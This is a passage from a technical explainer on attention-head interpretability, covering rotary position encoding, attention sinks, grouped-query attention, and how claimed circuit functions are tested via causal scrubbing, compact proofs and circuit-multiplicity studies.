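GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so W_QK reads position from the residual stream along with everything else. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which acts inside the head. It divides the query and the key into d_head/2 pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair f rotates by

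θ_f = b^(−2f/d_head) radians per token, for f = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1,

where b is typically 10,000. If R_i is the matrix that carries out all the rotations for position i, the score before scaling is

s_ij = (R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_j = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j.

Undoing the rotation for i and applying the one for j leaves a rotation for j − i. The head therefore has a family of QK matrices, one for each distance Δ = i − j:

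W_QK(Δ) = W_Q^T R_(−Δ) W_K.

In a rotary model, the plain product W_Q^T W_K is W_QK(0), the matrix for a position attending to itself. A token table made from this product is therefore exact only at distance zero, where the head can't bring in information from another position.

To see what the rotation does, take a single pair of coordinates. If the query's part has length |q| and angle α before rotation, and the key's part has length |k| and angle β, the pair contributes

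|q| |k| cos(α − β + Δθ_f).

For a previous-token head, the pair's contribution to the score needs to peak at Δ = 1, which happens when α − β = −θ_f. With θ_f = 1 and |q| |k| = 5, the contributions at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 2.7, 5 and 2.7. At distance 7, the pair has rotated almost a full turn from the peak and contributes 4.8. Other pairs rotate at different speeds, so adding their contributions can cancel this second peak.

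The slowest pair in a head of dimension 64 takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a rotation. A match in that pair keeps 99% of its strength over 1,000 tokens, so slow pairs are suited to content and fast pairs to position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found this division in Gemma 7B, where some heads use the fast pairs to attend by position. It also showed that, contrary to a common justification for rotary encoding, attention doesn't necessarily fade with distance, because the weights can place the peak at any distance. In partial rotary encoding, as *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes it, some pairs don't rotate, so their contribution is the same at every distance.

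Reading a separate table for every distance would be hopeless in a long text, but the whole family is a mixture of a few fixed matrices. For pair f, let a_f and b_f be the two corresponding rows of W_Q, and c_f and d_f those of W_K, all written as columns. Expanding the cosine gives

W_QK(Δ) = Σ_f [cos(Δθ_f) C_f − sin(Δθ_f) S_f],

where C_f = a_f c_f^T + b_f d_f^T and S_f = b_f c_f^T − a_f d_f^T. A head of dimension 64 has 32 matrices of each type. At distance zero the sines vanish, and the C's add up to the plain W_QK. The S's, which the plain product leaves out, are the part that distinguishes one step back from one step ahead.

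*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses this split, treating each pair as a complex number, so that S_f becomes the imaginary part. In rotary models, heads with a larger imaginary part tended to attend more to the previous token, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. The same calculation gave no significant correlation in GPT-2 and two other models without rotary encoding. The paper doesn't treat the correlations as evidence of cause, because all the quantities come from the same weights.

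Bushnaq and colleagues put the rotation between their query and key pieces and measured each pair's interaction at every distance. Some pairs interacted about equally at all distances, but the strength of others changed so much that the same two activations could affect attention differently depending on how far apart they were. Distance may also matter for heads that people think they understand. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), which studies heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, argues that earlier accounts of induction heads neglected the contribution of rotary encoding.

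Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so W_OV x_j is the same at any distance and OV tables need no correction for it. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values too, and reports better retrieval and in-context learning. If model developers adopt this, OV tables will also depend on distance.

### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head can output almost nothing by attending to it.

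If the first token contributes nothing, the head's output is

h_i ≈ (1 − A_i1) × (the output the head would have without the first token).

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and describes the factor 1 − A_i1 as an implicit gate. If the first token scores 6 and the others score 0, 3 and 0, the gate is 22.09 / (22.09 + 403.43), or about 0.05, and the head is nearly off. If the 3 is raised to 9, the gate rises to 0.95. The first token's score thus acts as a threshold that a matching token's score has to exceed.

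*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In the paper's example, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve some tasks accurately. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model's worst-case error is small enough, it must almost always put nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger. Attention on ordinary tokens at those positions would force W_OV to map them close to zero, but the model needs their content at the trigger.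 For models with more layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, and a model can solve the task without any sink.

Changes to softmax in language models support the same conclusion. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a version that adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. With this change, attention to the first token fell from 65% to 3.3%.

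*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how a real model, GPT-2 small, produces the sink, which the proof doesn't explain. Each head in GPT-2 small adds a learned constant b to its queries. This adds b^T W_K x_j to the score, a term that favours the same positions j whatever the attending position contains. The first-layer MLP turns the encoding of position 1 into very large values on a few coordinates, and b^T W_K has large entries on the same coordinates. The table shows how much attention the first position received on average in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

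| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set b to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's embedding but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights on three of the large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights on three random coordinates | 0.563 |

A QK table would miss much of this, because the query bias b isn't part of W_Q^T W_K. Many other models have attention sinks but no query biases, so they must produce the sinks in a different way.

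A strong sink doesn't prove that a head is inactive. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models, selecting heads separately for each input and setting their outputs to zero. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.6% of heads before accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by more than 1%. With the best of the other 11 measures for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Choosing the best of 11 gives the other measures an advantage, but the best was usually the same one, the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. In OLMo-2 7B, the figures were 0.4% for attention to the first token and 8.3% for the best other measure.

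Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that removing any single head with a strong sink hardly affected MMLU accuracy in three models. Removing many together did more damage, so these heads aren't all useless. At a pruning ratio of 25%, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.71 to 20.55, although its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631.

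Some sinks also write something useful. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two types in image models, with similar attention maps. One type had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size, and setting them to zero made little difference. The other had value vectors of ordinary size and added nearly the same update at every position. Removing that update changed the model's representations. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that even small sink values matter in models that handle several media, because they add a shared bias to every token.

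The image models let every position attend to every other, so a sink can gather information and pass it on. In a language model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. If that token is always the same start marker, it supplies a head with the same vector in every text, and only the attention weight on it varies. For such models, the evidence best supports the view that a sink usually works as an off switch for the head, and that some heads also use it to add a constant.

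### Rescaling and shared keys

Before a head reads the stream, the model divides each position's vector by a measure of its size. This keeps the vector's overall size mostly constant. In a head without biases, halving the rescaled vector at the attending position would halve all of that position's scores. Scores of 0, 3 and 0 would become 0, 1.5 and 0, and the middle token's weight would drop from 0.91 to 0.69. But the division also means that a feature contributes less to the score when other features make the vector longer, even if those features don't affect the score directly.

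Grouped-query attention ties heads together in another way. As *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) sets out, each head h keeps its own query matrix but shares a key matrix with the rest of its group g. The QK matrix becomes

W_QK^h(Δ) = (W_Q^h)^T R_(−Δ) W_K^g,

and similarly W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g. The heads in a group can look for different things and write to different places, but they all read the same directions at the attended position. If researchers alter the shared key to test one head, they alter the scores of the whole group, unless they give that head its own copy.

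### What current methods measure

Attribution graphs hold the attention pattern fixed, so they can show what a head moved on a given text but not whether changing a word would have changed where the head attended. QK attribution explains the scores behind the pattern while holding the rescaling fixed. It can be applied at every position, including to find the terms that lowered a competing position's score, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify which terms mattered. MAPS avoids the problem because it leaves attention out of its analysis.

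Friedman and colleagues measure competition, but look for one distractor at a time and only in a model without rotary encoding. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how each pair of pieces depends on distance. When they subtract a pair's contribution and apply softmax again, the result also includes competition, as does the circuit tracing by Franco, Rohr and colleagues. Ordinary ablation lets every later head respond through its own softmax but gives only the combined effect, while path patching freezes the other heads.

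A simple formula could help find the competitors that QK attribution leaves for manual inspection. If the score of position k rises by a small amount ε, the weight on another position j falls by about A_ij A_ik ε. Researchers could multiply each QK attribution term at a competing position by A_ij A_ik and sort the results. This would work for small changes, but it would rank low a token that gets almost no attention now but would take most of it if one more feature became active. To find such tokens, researchers would have to change the feature and recompute the softmax.

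## How a claimed function is tested

Researchers can run the same experiment on a head and still disagree about whether they have found the head's function, because they hold the claim to different standards. The table lists the common tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What researchers check | How a wrong description can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible label | The description fits the examples they looked at | People and language models see patterns in noise |
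| Correlation | The head's output varies with the property in the description | Another property varies with it too |
| Necessity | The model does worse without the head | Later layers needed the head for something else |
| Sufficiency | The model can still do the task with only the chosen heads | The list omits heads that matter in other conditions |
| Prediction | The description correctly forecasts behaviour on new text | A simpler guess gives the same forecast |
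| Guaranteed bound | A proof that uses the description guarantees a minimum accuracy | Brute calculation does most of the work in the proof |

Kadem and Zheng separate plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, whether it matches what the model does. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. They also describe Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 criteria for faithfulness, one of which is that an explanation shouldn't change between models that compute the same function. Claims about angles between a head's queries don't meet this criterion because those angles depend on the choice of basis R.

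A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation if nobody could have made it without that explanation. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when both names occur twice, but they concede that people could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. On these sentences the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which Wang and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's activations help AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that read only the transcript, though the study didn't test explanations of heads.

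### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit C is intact, let M be the full model, and let ∖ mean "without".

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score a lot.

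Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit of the right name, and head B does the same, but only when A is missing. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since it and the model both score 4. But if we remove A from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, so {A} isn't complete. The circuit {A, B} is complete, and it is also minimal, because removing B lowers the score by 4 once A is gone.

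In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A cruder circuit, with 13 of those heads and no backup or negative ones, came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone would favour it. They also compared each circuit with the model after removing the same heads from both, either random sets or whole classes. The cruder circuit's logit difference fell far below the model's, while the larger circuit's stayed close to it.

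However, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. A greedy search for bad cases found sets whose removal left the larger circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, and similarly large gaps for the cruder circuit. The larger circuit therefore isn't complete by the paper's own standard. It did pass the minimality test, although for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

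A circuit can also pass the minimality test with heads it doesn't need. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score, D adds 3 and E subtracts 3. Removing D or E alone changes the score by 3, so both seem necessary, and {A, D, E} passes all three tests. However, {A} also passes them, because D and E cancel out.

A more basic limitation is that all three criteria test which heads are on the list, not the functions assigned to them. Swapping the labels "Name Mover" and "Previous Token" would not change any score.

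### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also tests what each part is supposed to do. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the work of an AI safety organisation. It relies on the fact that a description implies which activations are interchangeable. If a head signals only whether a name has occurred before, its output on one text with a repeated name should serve equally well on another. The test works as follows:

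1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram that links parts of the model to simple quantities, such as "has this name occurred before?"
2. Pick a text and work backwards from the model's output.
3. If a part matters according to the diagram, replace its activation with one from a random text on which the quantity has the same value. If it doesn't matter, use any random text.
4. Do the same for the inputs to each part that matters, with new random texts.
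5. Compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

Redwood Research prefers to replace an activation with a real one from another text, rather than with zeros or an average, because this keeps the activation's usual range of values and removes only its connection with the current text.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, on text where induction often helps. Replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of that difference each hypothesis recovered, first for each of the heads' three inputs separately and then for all three together.

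| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account: query and value come from the token embedding, key from the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add other first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treat three heads that look for repeats as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

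The textbook account recovers only about a third of what these heads contribute, although it seemed complete when researchers multiplied out the matrices. It leaves out matches on several tokens and much of what the other first-layer heads write. Leaving the previous-token head and the three repeat-seeking heads intact raised the share recovered to 91%, but that hypothesis is less specific about what those heads do.

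A false hypothesis can still get a perfect score. Suppose every text consists of two binary tokens, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A head copies the first token to the output, so the model is right half of the time. The false hypothesis is that the head copies the second token. Scrubbing then keeps the second token fixed and randomises the first, which makes the output random. The model is still right half of the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives this example for a simple program instead of a head, and recommends looking at the loss on individual texts, where the error is visible.

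Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every name in the test texts follows a title, and only names do, "is a name" and "follows a title" permit the same replacements.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. A commenter replied that some explanations of toy models had held up quite well, such as the explanation of a model trained on modular arithmetic.

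### Compact proofs

Unlike a causal scrubbing score, which is an average over random replacements, a compact proof gives a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

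The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its QK table is close to rank 1, with the largest singular value about 620 times the next. The current token hardly affects the scores. Increasing an earlier number by one raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention it receives relative to the others by about 3.4. In the OV table, the diagonal entry is the largest in its column for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers.

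Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that use a model's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
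| Also use the account of what the head does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound terms separately even when they vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the model on every sequence requires no understanding of how it works. But the second proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can make the model answer incorrectly, a mixture of them can't either.

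The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, but one uses more knowledge. Suppose the model's margin is the sum of two terms. One is y, which can be anything from 0 to 10, and the other is −y plus something between 0 and 0.1, so the sum is never negative. Finding the worst case of each term separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, which is too low to show this. A proof that uses the fact that the second term depends mainly on y can cancel most of that term against the first before taking the worst case.

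A better explanation should therefore permit a shorter proof, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. When a proof treated the QK table as rank 1, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose table was closer to rank 1. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can score any mechanistic explanation this way, regardless of how they found it.

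But a true explanation can score badly. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, each approximation left a small error. They had to assume in their proof that these errors combine in the worst possible way, so the estimated total was far larger than the real one and the bound was useless. Avoiding this requires knowing why the errors don't build up, as well as what the head does. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

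*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs automatically for a four-layer model that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that describes several layers with one set of features. For attention, write x_i = μ_i + d_i, where μ_i is the average activation at position i over many texts and d_i is what is specific to this one. Leaving out constants and scaling, the score becomes

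x_i^T W_QK x_j = μ_i^T W_QK μ_j + μ_i^T W_QK d_j + d_i^T W_QK μ_j + d_i^T W_QK d_j.

The term μ_i^T W_QK μ_j shows whether the head prefers nearby positions, and μ_i^T W_QK d_j shows which tokens it favours regardless of the current token. The term d_i^T W_QK μ_j usually adds about the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it. The remaining term, d_i^T W_QK d_j, captures specific matches. The crosscoder splits this term into pairs of features, much as QK attribution does. In one example, a single pair was much stronger than all the others. If a few pairs usually suffice, a proof could consist of checking those pairs and bounding the rest with little computation.

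The work doesn't give a proof for attention because it doesn't yet cover the OV side or the rescaling of the stream. Its method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, since each layer can magnify errors from the one before. If each layer magnified an error tenfold, an initial error of 0.1 would reach 1,000 after four layers.

### More than one right description

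Several incompatible descriptions may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking for each of the two acceptable cases separately.

A search of the network found 85 subnetworks that do the task perfectly, and each can be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. A second test started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations between inputs always had the effect that one of the algorithms predicts. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

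The counts overstate the disagreement. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, and the subnetworks had to pass only a test of faithfulness, not completeness or minimality. But the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two to five neurons. The number fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four, which is mildly encouraging for language models.

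Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in transformers. They ran an automatic circuit search 75 times on five Pythia models, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens. Some runs used common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

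Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look much better than they are. Many studies keep all of a chosen head's outgoing connections, so a previous-token head, for example, can feed every later head, not just the induction head's key. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since Makou and colleagues mainly varied the tokens and kept the search method fixed. But we can't assume that two different circuits for the same task are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit under the conditions that produced the others.

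One response is to use stronger interventions. The circuits {A} and {A, D, E} both pass Wang and colleagues' criteria, but adversarial ablation distinguishes them, because restoring only E to the smaller circuit lowers its score by 3. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving any part out. They take this idea from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Geiger (2025) expresses patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and SAEs in terms of that theory, which makes their assumptions easier to compare.

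Bushnaq and colleagues add constraints on the weights. The pieces into which they divide the weight matrices must sum to the originals, so an explanation can't leave out part of the model unnoticed. They consider pieces that meet all the method's requirements strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, assuming real networks have such mechanisms. The constraints rule out many rival explanations but may leave more than one.

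Others may accept several descriptions as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since it didn't single one out in their experiments.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the description is for. Any description that reliably predicts how a model continues ordinary text is enough for making those predictions, but removing a behaviour by editing a head requires knowing more, because descriptions that place the behaviour in different heads call for different edits. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also warns that mechanisms that behave identically on the test data may behave very differently on other inputs.
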